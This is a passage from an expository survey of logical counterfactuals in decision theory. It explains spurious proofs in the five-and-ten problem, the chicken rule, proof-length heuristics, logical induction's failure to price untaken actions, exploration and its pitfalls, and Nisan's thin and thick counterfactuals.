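Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, so the agent takes the 5. S is now provable without any assumption, and steps 3 to 6 describe what actually happens. The spurious proof is valid, so the agent has made no error in logic.

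This derivation does not work for every proof-based agent. Steps 1 and 5 infer "the agent finds a proof" from "a proof exists", which requires detailed knowledge of the search order. If Peano arithmetic could always justify that inference, it could also prove, in the same way, that the agent takes the 10, and would therefore be inconsistent.

A biased search can have the same effect. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, 2012) describes an agent that acts on any valid proof it receives from a helper program. The helper looks only for a proof that taking the 5 yields 5 and not taking it yields at most 5. If this claim is provable, the helper hands over the proof and the agent takes the 5, which makes the claim true. By Löb's theorem, the claim is therefore provable. Checking the proof doesn't protect the agent, because the proof is valid.

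### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov, who developed the 2011 model with Slepnev, found a way to block these proofs. Before looking for theorems about utility, the agent checks each action for a proof in Peano arithmetic that the agent will not take it. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule. The agent needs a halting oracle to apply the rule, since no finite search can show that a proof doesn't exist.

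The rule interrupts the derivation after step 3. If Peano arithmetic proves that the agent will not take the 10, the agent takes the 10. Step 6 no longer follows, so Löb's theorem lacks its premise.

Slepnev's argument for the rule is more general. If Peano arithmetic proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent would take it, and Peano arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. Assuming Peano arithmetic proves only truths, it never proves this about any action, so the agent never has to act on the rule. It also doesn't prove spurious theorems about utility, because a proof that taking the 10 yields 0, combined with the genuine proof that it yields 10, would prove that the agent doesn't take the 10. Only the two genuine theorems remain, so the agent takes the 10.

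The chicken rule makes precise the idea that an agent may suppose anything it doesn't yet know to be false. The agent's action is still fully determined, and someone who assumes that Peano arithmetic is sound can prove that the agent takes the 10. But Peano arithmetic itself can't rule out either action, so supposing either one is consistent with everything it proves.

Philosophers had already considered limits on predicting one's own choices. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, proposes a principle of acyclicity for choices, similar to the principles that Bertrand Russell and others adopted to avoid the logical paradoxes. This principle implies restrictions on self-prediction that Levi and Spohn had proposed. The principle and these restrictions are rules about how an agent should reason, whereas the chicken rule makes the prediction impossible by changing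 what the agent would do.

Benson-Tilsen finds this unappealing because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. An agent able to edit its own code also might not keep the rule. If it would rather delete the rule, it lacks reflective stability, which means having no incentive to replace one's own way of deciding. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. An agent that takes any action it assigns probability zero may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every ordinary fraction. The usual substitute is exploration, in which the agent takes each action with some small probability.

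### Asking about the best outcome first

An agent with a halting oracle does not need a separate chicken rule if it queries the oracle in the right order. The algorithm in Soares and Fallenstein lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks the actions in turn and takes the first one that Peano arithmetic proves leads to that outcome.

In the five-and-ten problem, this agent might first ask whether taking the 5 provably yields 10. Since taking the 5 provably yields 5, the answer could be yes only if Peano arithmetic proved that the agent doesn't take the 5. But the agent would take the 5 if the answer were yes, so the answer must be no. The agent then asks whether taking the 10 provably yields 10, finds that it does, and takes the 10.

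If the agent asks about the 10 first, it stops at once. Peano arithmetic can then prove that the agent takes the 10, and therefore also that taking the 5 would yield 10. This theorem is spurious but harmless, because it makes the rejected action look no better than the one the agent has already taken. In general, either the agent gets the best outcome on its list or there are no spurious theorems about its actions.

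The rule also disappears when sentences of arithmetic replace the programs. In *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, Slepnev writes Newcomb's problem as a few equivalences, such as "the predictor foresees one box if and only if the agent takes one box". The agent's own sentence goes through the outcomes from best to worst, as above. Provability logic, a modal logic in which □ means "Peano arithmetic proves", is enough for this analysis. It is decidable, meaning a computer can always work out in finite time whether a sentence is one of its theorems, so no oracle is necessary. The agent takes only box B.

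A comment on *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* concludes that the five-and-ten problem arises from "the approximation, not the thing being approximated". This is largely right. An agent with an oracle gets a definite no to each question about a better outcome before moving on to a worse one. An agent that lists proofs one by one never gets that answer, because it has to stop searching at some point, and the next proof might always show that a better outcome is available.

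But even with an oracle, which all of Benson-Tilsen's agents have, an agent can still fail. If it first asks whether taking the 10 yields 0, and whether taking the 5 yields 5, it takes the 5. Benson-Tilsen proves that if a designer knows only the possible actions and outcomes, the only search order sure to get the best result starts by checking every action for the highest possible outcome. This order builds in the chicken rule, because a proof that the agent won't take an action makes that action look as good as possible, so the agent wants to take it.

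The guarantee also covers only the agent's choice of its own action. The algorithm can still produce wrong conclusions about another program, such as the one that always outputs Low, because that program's output does not depend on proofs about itself.

### Short proofs and long ones

The order of the search would not matter if we could tell honest theorems from spurious ones directly. Their proofs often differ. The honest proof that taking the 10 yields 10 derives the result from the code of U, without using any facts about how A decides. A typical spurious proof first shows that A will not take the 10, perhaps by simulating A in full. In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), Slepnev asks whether we could therefore give more weight to counterfactuals with shorter proofs.

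The lengths still have to become probabilities. We could give a theorem with a proof of length *L* some probability P(*L*) that falls as *L* grows. But in a complicated problem every relevant proof may be long, and then all the possible results of an action would get almost no probability. Slepnev's remedy is to divide by the total. If the competing results of one action have proofs of lengths L₁, L₂ and so on, the first gets

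$$\frac{P(L_1)}{P(L_1) + P(L_2) + \cdots}$$

Suppose each extra symbol halves P, and the only two candidates have proofs of 20 and 23 symbols. P is eight times as large for the shorter proof, so the probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9.

The formula can be interpreted as drawing valid proofs at random, with short ones more likely. Among the proofs that lead from "A = *a*" to some claim about the value of U, the probability of *u* is the share that ends in "U = *u*". For each action, the probabilities of the possible utilities add up to 1. For the action the agent takes, the true utility has probability 1, because no valid proof leads from a true premise to a false conclusion.

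For the other actions, this approach works reliably only if honest proofs are shorter than spurious ones, and they need not be. In the 2012 post on self-fulfilling proofs, cousin_it adds a long computation to the branch of U that pays out the 10. The honest proof has to follow the computation to its end, while the spurious proof only needs to show that the agent never enters that branch, so the spurious proof may now be shorter. If the computation ended in 0 instead of 10, the agent might correctly take the 5 because of a spurious proof. Slepnev adds, in a comment on the 2011 post, that someone could adjust the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

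At a MIRI workshop, Scott Garrabrant proposed a more cautious, informal conjecture that Y is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of X if the shortest proof of "X implies Y" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "X implies not Y". The conjecture gives only a sufficient condition and leaves "much shorter" and "legitimate" undefined. Sam Eisenstat nevertheless found a counterexample, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* traces the failure to a short proof that goes backwards from an action to its cause.

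*Proof length and logical counterfactuals revisited* tries to rescue the conjecture with an explicit formula. Let S be a set of axioms that includes the false supposition "A = *a*", and let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from S. The value of φ is then

$$\nu_S(\varphi) = \frac{d(\neg\varphi)}{d(\neg\varphi) + d(\varphi)}$$

S is inconsistent, so it proves every sentence and its negation, but one proof may be much longer than the other. If φ takes 100 symbols to prove and its negation takes 900, φ has a value of 0.9.

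If the shortest proof of a contradiction from S has length *N*, these values all lie between 1/(*N* + 2) and (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), so they can be close to 0 or 1 only when *N* is large. This fits some intuitions about impossible suppositions. A mathematician can say a good deal about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, since refuting that supposition takes a very long proof. Hardly anything definite follows from 1 + 1 = 3, which leads to a contradiction in a few steps. The bound fits the history of set theory less well. Mathematicians reasoned coherently from the early axioms before Russell noticed that a contradiction followed from them in a few steps.

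The values don't always behave like probabilities, either. Take two unrelated sentences φ and θ with proofs of length *N*/2 and *N*/3, and suppose the shortest way to prove their negations is to derive the contradiction first. Then φ has a value of about 2/3, "φ and θ" has a value of about 6/11, and "φ but not θ" has a value of at least 1/4. Whenever φ is true, exactly one of the last two is true, so their probabilities should add up to 2/3, but their values add up to at least 0.79. The sums are approximately right when one of the sentences involved, or its negation, has a proof much shorter than *N*.

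Mathematicians save time by adding facts they have proved to their starting points. According to a comment on the post, an agent that did the same would change its counterfactuals merely by remembering a theorem, because the added fact would shorten some proofs more than others. Eisenstat later found a counterexample to a version of the revived conjecture as well.

### When there is nothing to prove

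All of these methods need proofs about what each action leads to. In the 2011 model, an agent that can't find one for some action is instructed to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that their algorithm identifies the best action only if there is a proof that it leads to a good outcome. Such a proof may not exist in a world with random events, or when other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

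Limited computing power makes the problem far more common. According to a reply to the comment about approximation, proofs can handle the five-and-ten problem, but it stands in for harder problems in which the agent doesn't have the computing power to prove any statement of the form "A = *a* implies U = *u*" and must generalise from experience. A proof-based agent then has no basis for predicting the result of an action, whereas an agent that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements could still judge one result more likely than another.

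Such probabilities bring back the difficulty about actions not taken, as a comment on Slepnev's 2010 post shows. Let U return 1,000 if A = 1 and 5 otherwise. An agent assigns 99% probability to each of "A = 1 implies U = 1" and "A = 2 implies U = 5", so it returns 2 and gets 5. Both implications are then true, so scoring the agent's probabilities against the truth would reveal almost no error.

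## Why does logical induction not already define them?

An agent that can't prove what its actions lead to needs probabilities for mathematical sentences. Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the theory and an algorithm that satisfies it. The algorithm gives a probability to every sentence, including "A = 10 and U = 10", so an agent could calculate the expected value of U conditional on each action and choose the action with the highest. This can go wrong because the theory measures how good probabilities are by the bets someone could win against them, and nobody can win a bet about the result of an action the agent never takes.

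### Prices for sentences

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. Each sentence has a contract worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence, and must buy or sell contracts at that price. A price of 0.75 means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 75%.

A slow deductive process lists theorems. In the standard example, the list on day *n* contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner can read this list, but it should also give sensible prices to sentences that are not on it yet.

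A trader is a betting strategy that buys and sells at these prices. It is efficient if it can work out its orders for day *n* in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. To value a trader's holdings on day *n*, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of assigning true and false to the sentences that agrees with the theorems listed so far and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". Each such assignment W gives the holdings some value. If *T*ᵢ stands for the trades of day *i*, including the cash paid, and *D*ₙ for the theorems listed by day *n*, the possible values over all days are

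$$\left\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ consistent with } D_n \right\}$$

A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits. A trader exploits the prices if the possible values of its holdings never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one contract a day. Once the sentence is on the list of proved theorems, every contract is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day while risking only what it spent before then. These prices therefore do not form a logical inductor. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose it spends $5 on ten contracts for one sentence at 20 cents each and ten for another at 30 cents each. If "at least one of these two sentences is true" then becomes a theorem, the contracts are together worth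 at least $10.

Older arguments for the laws of probability also rely on betting. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a reasoner who breaks those laws will accept a combination of bets that is certain to lose, known as a Dutch book. Yuan (2016) explains in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that only a logically omniscient reasoner can avoid every Dutch book. A bookmaker who has computed some distant digit of pi can sell a bet that is sure to lose to a reasoner who doesn't know the digit. Logical induction permits such losses, provided no efficient bookmaker can win unlimited amounts at limited risk.

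The algorithm in the 2016 paper computes prices that meet this weaker standard, even though there are infinitely many traders and they can see the prices. It simulates more and more of the traders, combines them into one very large trader, and sets prices at which that trader has nothing to gain. A comment on Yuan's post explains that such prices exist because the rules require a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must therefore do neither at some price in between.

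Continuity matters most for sentences about the prices themselves, such as "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy it, but at 50 cents or more it is false and they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would be stable. Because they can't, a logical inductor learns to price such sentences so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell whether the price is below 50 cents. This is useful for decision theory because when an agent consults a logical inductor about its own action, the action depends on the answer.

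### From one half to zero

Take the sentence "the Nth digit of pi is even", where N is so large that the deductive process won't reach that digit for a very long time. Suppose the digit is 7.

A logical inductor's guarantees concern what happens eventually, so its prices in the first days can be anything. Someone can change its prices on any finite number of days, for instance by setting every price on day 23 to zero, and it will still be a logical inductor.

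Once the inductor has had time to learn about the digits of pi, the price of a sentence like this one will be close to 50 cents. Suppose it kept offering such sentences at 40 cents. A trader could buy a contract on one digit, wait until the deductive process had computed that digit, and then buy a contract on another. If about half of the digits are even, the trader gains 10 cents per contract on average. Because it holds only one contract at a time, it can keep accumulating gains while its risk stays limited. If the price stayed at 60 cents, the trader could sell instead. Only prices near 50 cents leave the trader no way to profit, assuming that no efficient method can find a pattern in the digits.

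Much later, the deductive process computes the digit and gets 7. The contract is now worthless, and traders can sell it at a sure profit while its price is above zero, which pushes the price towards zero. If the digit had been 8, the price would have risen towards $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem for each part of this story. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be sentences that a program can write down efficiently, of which a proportion *p* are true, with no efficient way of picking out a group that is true more or less often. Then the price of φₙ on day *n* approaches *p*:

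$$\lim_{n\to\infty} P_n(\varphi_n) = p$$

Here the sentence changes every day. The price of a fixed sentence φ approaches 1 if φ is provable and 0 if its negation is. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability.

### Why this looked promising

Some of the other guarantees seem well suited to decision theory. If a program can efficiently write down a series of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches 1, even if its proof is so long that the deductive process won't list the theorem until much later. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but Peano arithmetic can't prove this general claim. It can still prove the claim for each input by working through the computation. A logical inductor will learn to expect one of these three outputs without running the program, and the prices of "it outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" will add up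 to about $1 even while the inductor can't tell which is right.

The same ability could help an agent recognise disguised copies of itself. A predictor might run a scrambled version of the agent's program on a long series of problems. If the two programs give the same output on every problem, and Peano arithmetic can prove each match, the inductor will learn to assign a probability near zero to "the agent takes only box B and the predictor's program says it takes both". Nobody has to draw an arrow between the two programs or decide whether they share a node.

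There is no computable limit on how long logical induction may take to learn, and it can't focus on the sentences that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. Even with unlimited time, its guarantees don't cover the sentences an agent needs to evaluate the actions it rejects.

### Bets with a condition

The conditional price of φ given ψ has the usual definition:

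$$P_n(\varphi \mid \psi) = \frac{P_n(\varphi \wedge \psi)}{P_n(\psi)}$$

The symbol ∧ means "and". On some days the price of "φ and ψ" might be 12 cents and the price of ψ only 1 cent. Dividing them would give a conditional probability of 1,200%, so the definition caps the result at 1. It also sets the result to 1 whenever the price of ψ is zero. Garrabrant and colleagues adopt this convention to simplify their proofs, and suggest that one may justify it by the principle that everything follows from a contradiction. If an agent prices "I take the 10" at zero, the convention assigns probability 1 both to getting 0 and to getting 10 given that it takes the 10, which is the same useless answer that the material conditional gives.

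When ψ has a positive price, traders can bet at the conditional price by combining ordinary contracts. Let ψ be "the agent takes the 10", priced at 20 cents, and let φ be "U = 10". If "φ and ψ" costs 5 cents, the conditional price of φ given ψ is 5/20, or 25 cents. A trader buys one contract on "φ and ψ" for 5 cents and sells a quarter of a contract on ψ for 5 cents. The combination costs nothing and pays out as follows.

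| What happens | Contract on "φ and ψ" | Quarter contract sold on ψ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the 10, U = 10 | +$1.00 | −$0.25 | +$0.75 |
| Agent takes the 10, U is not 10 | $0 | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |
| Agent takes the 5 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the agent takes the 10, the trader is in the same position as someone who paid 25 cents for a contract on "U = 10". If the agent takes the 5, it is as though the seller had refunded the 25 cents. The combination is called a conditional contract.

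Garrabrant and colleagues use these contracts to prove that conditional prices have the same guarantees. Conditioning all the prices of a logical inductor on ψ produces a logical inductor for the original axioms together with ψ. This seems to provide a theory of suppositions, in which an agent would condition on "I take the 10" and get well-behaved beliefs about a world in which it takes the 10.

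The theorem holds for every ψ, including false ones, but it holds trivially when ψ contradicts the axioms. A trader exploits a set of prices only if its holdings reach unlimited values under assignments of true and false that agree with the theorems proved so far. Once the deductive process has refuted ψ, no assignment agrees with both ψ and the theorems. A trader's holdings then have no possible values, so no trader can exploit the prices, and any prices meet the criterion.

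The 2016 paper lists seventeen properties that people have wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, including reasonable answers to counterpossible questions. The algorithm has the first twelve properties, but the paper calls its handling of counterpossibles "interesting but unclear". Its example is Fermat's Last Theorem. In 1993 a mathematician could say that if the theorem were false, there would be non-modular elliptic curves. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, classical logic equally allows the claim that if it were false, 1 would equal 2.

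A logical inductor has to allow for a theorem's being false until the deductive process rules this out. Garrabrant and colleagues think the inductor's beliefs about that case are probably reasonable if the proof takes a long time to arrive, but they have not proved this. Their optimism also seems better suited to a conjecture like Fermat's Last Theorem than to an agent's choice of action. An agent that expects bad results from an action will avoid the action because of that expectation, whereas what people expected to follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false had no effect on whether it was true.

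### The wealthy trader

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a post by Garrabrant, gives a precise example of this worry. An agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day. On day *n* it takes an action Aₙ, either 5 or 10, and its utility Uₙ equals Aₙ. It uses a logical inductor to work out the expectation of Uₙ conditional on each action, and takes the action with the higher expectation. We would like to prove that such an agent learns to take the 10, but Garrabrant shows that with some logical inductors it takes the 5.

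The construction follows the algorithm of the 2016 paper, except that a single trader starts with most of the money.

1. Each day this trader spends its money on conditional contracts. It holds the expected utility of taking the 5 at 5, and pushes the expected utility of taking the 10 down to, say, 1.
2. The agent compares 5 with 1 and takes the 5.
3. By the next day the deductive process has worked out that the agent took the 5 and got 5. The trader's bets about the 5 were accurate, so it loses nothing on them.
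4. The agent did not take the 10, so the trader gets a refund on its bets about the 10.
5. The trader still has all its money, and it repeats the whole procedure.

If the deductive process takes more than a day to work out the result, the trader can do the same on days spaced far enough apart.

Other traders may price the 10 correctly and can bet against the wealthy one. But they get refunds too, so they never earn enough to move the price. No trader makes unlimited gains, so the prices satisfy the definition of a logical inductor even though the agent takes the wrong banknote every time.

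This is compatible with the guarantee about theorems. "If the agent takes the 10, then U = 10" follows from the code in a few steps, so the guarantee applies, and the price of "the agent takes the 10 and U = 0" must approach zero. But the price of "the agent takes the 10" also approaches zero, and the conditional probability is the ratio of the first price to the second. Suppose the prices have reached 0.0009 and 0.001. Each is within a thousandth of the correct value, zero, yet the conditional probability that U = 0 is 90%. If the remaining 10% is on U = 10, the expected utility of taking the 10 is 1. Both prices can keep shrinking forever without the ratio changing.

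Spurious proofs lead to the same behaviour. In both cases, according to Demski and Garrabrant, a bad counterfactual makes an action look poor, so the agent avoids it, which may remove the feedback that would have corrected the counterfactual. The wealthy trader's version is in one way more troubling because it can arise from an unlucky starting distribution of money alone, without Löb's theorem or any other self-reference.

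One commenter asked whether a trader with most of the money represents the real difficulty or is just an odd special case. The respondent said that logical inductors are hard to analyse in detail, so researchers often have to reason about the worst case. They expected problems found this way to correspond to real problems in extremely capable agents, but called that a difficult question. The example therefore does not show how often an inductor would fail if money were spread more evenly among its traders.

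However, a single bad case is enough to show that the criterion does not define logical counterfactuals. We could just as well give most of the money to a trader that prices the 10 at 10. The agent would then take the 10, and this trader would not lose anything either. Both sets of prices satisfy the criterion but imply different payoffs for taking the 10, so the criterion does not determine that payoff.

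### What proofs can repair

Another reply in the comments fixes the example by requiring the inductor to give probability 1 to everything the deductive process has already proved, and to respect the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" exactly on every day. An ordinary logical inductor only has to do so eventually. "If the agent takes the 10, then U = 10" has a short proof, so its price is exactly 1, and the price of "the agent takes the 10 and U = 0" is exactly 0. The conditional probability that U = 0 is this second price divided by the price of "the agent takes the 10", so it is also 0 as long as the agent taking the 10 has a positive price. The wealthy trader can no longer cause a large error in the ratio of two small prices, and the agent takes the 10.

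This fixes the example but not the harder problems it represents, in which the agent can't prove what its actions lead to. Suppose we replace the 10 with a sealed box. The amount of money inside is set by a long computation, different each day, that the agent can't finish before it chooses. The amount has never been below 8, so the inductor has learned from earlier days to assign 99.9% probability to "today's box contains at least 8". The wealthy trader can accept this and still hold the price of "the agent takes the box" at 0.0005 and the price of "the agent takes the box and it is empty" at 0.00045. The probability that the box is empty, given that the agent takes it, is then 90%. These prices amount to the opinion that the agent would take the box only on one of the rare days when it is empty. Nobody can refute this opinion if the agent always takes the 5.

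Requiring a minimum price for each action would not make the wealthy trader lose money unless the agent sometimes took the action. A commenter proposed giving money to extra traders before every decision, so that each action would start with a probability of at least some small number ε and the wealthy trader would have to lose its money. But whether a conditional contract is refunded depends on what the agent does, regardless of the probability the market gave the action beforehand. The wealthy trader gets its refund on every untaken action, even one priced at 30 cents.

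### Exploration

An agent that explores with a small probability ε does this. The agent is a deterministic program, so it uses pseudorandom numbers, which come from a computation but look random to anyone who can't run that computation in time.

This works in the five-and-ten problem. On some days the agent takes the 10 only because it is exploring, and it gets 10, which settles the wealthy trader's bets about the 10. If the trader has been selling conditional contracts on "U = 10" for 10 cents, it loses 90 cents on each one. The traders who priced the 10 correctly collect these losses, which continue until the wealthy trader runs out of money and can no longer hold the price down. According to *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, the agent ends up taking the 10 on all but a proportion ε of days.

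The agent must not be able to foresee when it will explore. Demski and Garrabrant explain that an agent that knew it was not about to explore could treat that as a separate kind of situation, where the lessons of exploring don't apply. In a logical inductor, the wealthy trader could then price the 10 accurately on exploring days and misprice it on all the others. They suggest that a good way to implement exploration is to have the agent take a different action when it is too sure which one it will take, which makes exploration a probabilistic version of the chicken rule.

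Exploration makes the agent sometimes do things it has good reason to avoid. An agent that explores a ruinous option once in a thousand decisions will do so about ten times in ten thousand, and even once may be too often. Making ε smaller reduces the danger, but the agent then waits longer for each piece of evidence.

Garrabrant considers another drawback more serious. An agent that explores can take an action either because it has the highest expected utility or because the pseudorandom numbers required it. If the agent usually rejects an action, it learns about that action largely from the second case, but it needs to know about the first. The two cases can differ, for example, in how long the program runs and in how well others can predict the action.

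Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that explores and is interviewing for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's code, and wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. Stealing as a rare exploratory act may turn out very well for the agent, because the interviewer may have been unable to foresee it or may see no point in punishing a single anomaly. But if the agent concludes that stealing works out well and makes it a habit, the interviewer will see this in the agent's character and not hire it.

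Something similar happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that has about the same computing power and tries to imitate the agent by predicting it. Suppose both start by cooperating and get 2 each. When the agent defects to explore, the opponent can't foresee it and still cooperates, so the agent gets 3. The agent learns from these cases that defecting is better and begins to defect on purpose. The opponent notices the trend and defects more often too. But on any given day the opponent's choice doesn't vary with the agent's exploration, so the agent treats that choice as independent of its own and keeps defecting, which leaves both with 1.

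### A predictor that knows no more than the agent

Garrabrant's clearest example changes the utility function of the five-and-ten problem. The agent still receives the amount it takes, but it also gets a larger reward for being predicted to take the 5. The prediction is the price that the agent's own logical inductor gives to "A = 5" on that day. With a reward of 10 for a confident prediction, the utility is

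$$U = A + 10 \cdot P(A = 5)$$

This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has exactly the same information as the agent. Taking the 5 corresponds to taking only box B. An agent known to always take the 5 gets 5 + 10 × 1 = 15, while one that always takes the 10 gets 10 + 10 × 0 = 10. So it is better to be an agent that takes the 5.

Now suppose the agent explores, so that each day it has a 1% chance of taking the action it would not otherwise have taken. The inductor can't predict which days these will be, so its price for "A = 5" is the same on exploring days as on ordinary ones.

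| What the agent usually does | Price of "A = 5" | Utility on an ordinary day | Utility on an exploring day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the 5 | 0.99 | 5 + 9.9 = 14.9 | 10 + 9.9 = 19.9 |
| Takes the 10 | 0.01 | 10 + 0.1 = 10.1 | 5 + 0.1 = 5.1 |

An agent that usually takes the 5 gets 5 more whenever it explores, so it learns to take the 10. As it learns, the price of "A = 5" and the agent's utility both fall, but at every price the 10 still yields 5 more than the 5 does. Once the agent usually takes the 10, it gets 5 less whenever it explores, so it keeps taking the 10. It then averages 10.05 a day, including the days when it explores, whereas an agent that usually takes the 5 averages 14.95.

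The result is surprising because the agent maximises conditional expectation, which favours taking only box B in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. But here the prediction is one of the agent's own current probabilities, and a logical inductor learns to have accurate beliefs about those, so the agent can know the prediction before it acts. Its action then provides no further evidence about the prediction, so the agent treats the prediction as fixed, just as a causal agent treats the contents of box B as fixed.

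Causal decision theorists could accept this outcome because, on their view, the price is already settled when the agent acts, so the extra 5 is a real gain. The data from exploration support them in a sense, since every comparison in the table is correct for a departure that nobody could foresee. But the agent wanted to know what would happen if its reasoning led it to take the 5. The inductor has learned how the agent reasons, so in that case it would have predicted the choice. If counterfactuals have to change accurate predictions along with the action, the ones the agent learns by exploring are wrong. An agent that could choose its own program beforehand would also prefer one that usually takes the 5, so this agent is not reflectively stable.

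The failure occurs only if the predictor is no better informed than the agent. A much more powerful predictor could foresee the exploration. The agent would then get 15 whenever it explored by taking the 5 and 10 whenever it explored by taking the 10, so it would learn to take the 5. An agent can therefore learn from exploration about predictors that can predict its pseudorandom numbers, but not about copies of itself or other agents of similar ability, because they can predict only what it usually does.

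## Can counterfactuals be added to a logical inductor?

A logical inductor gives an agent a joint probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of sentences. This distribution doesn't determine what would have happened otherwise, even in everyday cases. *Counterfactuals, thick and thin* (Nisan, 2018) describes someone who guesses heads when a coin lands tails. If this person had guessed tails, the coin would presumably still have landed tails, and the guess would have been right.

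We can also describe the situation by the guess and by whether it differs from the coin, which it does. If we change the guess to tails and hold the difference fixed, the coin would have landed heads. Nisan calls this clearly silly, but the probabilities give no reason to reject it. If the guess and the coin are independent and each is equally likely to be heads or tails, all four combinations have probability one quarter, so the guess carries no information about the coin or about whether the two differ. A commenter thought that speaking might disturb the toss, and Nisan agreed that the guess should come after the toss but before anyone sees the coin.

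### Thin and thick counterfactuals

Nisan uses "thin counterfactual" for any assignment of counterfactuals that fits the given probabilities. Under a thick concept, one of these assignments is better than the others.

In the simplest case, the action A is independent of another variable C, and all values of C are equally likely. A thin counterfactual is then a choice, for each action *a*, of a permutation φₐ, which rearranges the values of C. If the agent did *a* and C had the value *c*, then under action *a*′ the value of C would have been

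$$\varphi_{a'}\big(\varphi_a^{-1}(c)\big)$$

One undoes the rearrangement for *a* to get a hidden value that doesn't depend on the action, then applies the rearrangement for *a*′ to that value. Leaving heads and tails in place for both guesses holds the coin fixed. Swapping them only for a guess of heads holds the difference fixed. With two possible guesses and a six-sided die in place of the coin, there would be 720 different answers to choose from.

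A more general definition covers an action A and a variable Y that may be correlated. A thin counterfactual is then a further variable Z, independent of A, such that anyone who knows A can work out Y from Z and Z from Y. The most general definition also lets Y depend partly on chance once A and Z are fixed. Let κ(*a*) be the distribution of Y given action *a*, and λ(*a*, *z*) its distribution given both *a* and *z*. The condition is

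$$\int_Z \lambda(a, z)\, dz = \kappa(a) \quad \text{for every } a$$

In words, averaging over whatever we hold fixed must give back the original probabilities.

If an agent has only a joint distribution, κ(*a*) is the ordinary conditional distribution. So before the agent learns anything about Y, every thin counterfactual gives an action the same value, its conditional expectation. The choice of counterfactual matters once the agent knows something about Y, as the person who has seen the coin does. An agent with a well-developed logical inductor is in this position, because it may already know its own action and much about the world. Thin counterfactuals also share a fault with conditional expectation. In the smoking case, a functional agent holds the lesion fixed, but the lesion is correlated with smoking, so holding it fixed isn't a thin counterfactual.

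In ordinary life, we can use a causal model to determine which answer is right. In *Probabilities of causation*, Pearl adds equations to a causal graph. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of its causes and a background factor. To answer a "what if" question, we use what happened to update the probabilities of the background factors, and then intervene on the graph as usual. The equation for the coin might be "coin = *u*", where *u* stands for everything that influences the toss. If the coin landed tails, then *u* is tails, and the coin would have landed tails whatever the guess. In a different model, the coin equals *u* after a guess of tails and the reverse of *u* after a guess of heads. This model gives the same probabilities but implies that the coin would have landed heads had the guess been different. Pearl notes that even the probabilities and the causal graph together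 don't generally settle such questions, because the answers depend on the exact equations.

Experiments don't settle counterfactuals either. *What is a Counterfactual* describes a game in which a player wins if her number is within 1 of the roll of a die. Mary plays 2 and loses, so the roll was 4, 5 or 6. If she had played 4 and the roll had been the same, her chance of winning would have been 2/3. But perhaps the dealer rolls with a different hand for different bets. Then a bet on 4 would have led to a fresh roll, and her chance would have been 1/2. An experiment that assigned numbers to a thousand players wouldn't reveal which kind of dealer they had. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that for almost all causal models, observations don't determine the effects of interventions, and experiments don't determine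 what would have happened otherwise.

A thick concept of counterfactuals for logical uncertainty would need a replacement for Pearl's equations that specifies which mathematical facts stay the same when the agent's output changes and how the others change. Logical induction provides only the joint distribution, and Nisan wrote in 2018 that nobody had yet formalised a thick concept for this setting.

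### Holding the simpler fact fixed

A commenter on Nisan's post suggested ordering sentences by simplicity and holding the simpler one fixed. "The coin landed tails" is simpler than "the guess and the coin differ", so we hold the coin fixed, which is the obvious answer. But the commenter also noted that if we treat the difference as basic, we have to define the coin in terms of the guess and the difference, and the coin becomes the more complicated fact. The order might then be arbitrary, much as a choice of axioms is.

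Even in an agreed language, the rule can pick the wrong fact. Suppose the agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a program that runs a copy of the agent. The program makes the same move as the copy if some distant digit of pi is even and the opposite move if it is odd. If the agent is evenly uncertain about both its own move and the digit, each of the four combinations of moves has probability one quarter, as with the guess and the coin.

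The rule holds the opponent's move fixed because "the opponent cooperates" is simpler than "the two moves differ". But the opponent runs the agent's code, so its move would have changed with the agent's. The digit would have stayed the same, and so would the answer to whether the two moves differ. The probabilities match those of the coin example, but the correct answer is reversed, so no rule based on these probabilities alone can be right in both cases. A measure of simplicity would need the missing information, which is how the opponent's program works.

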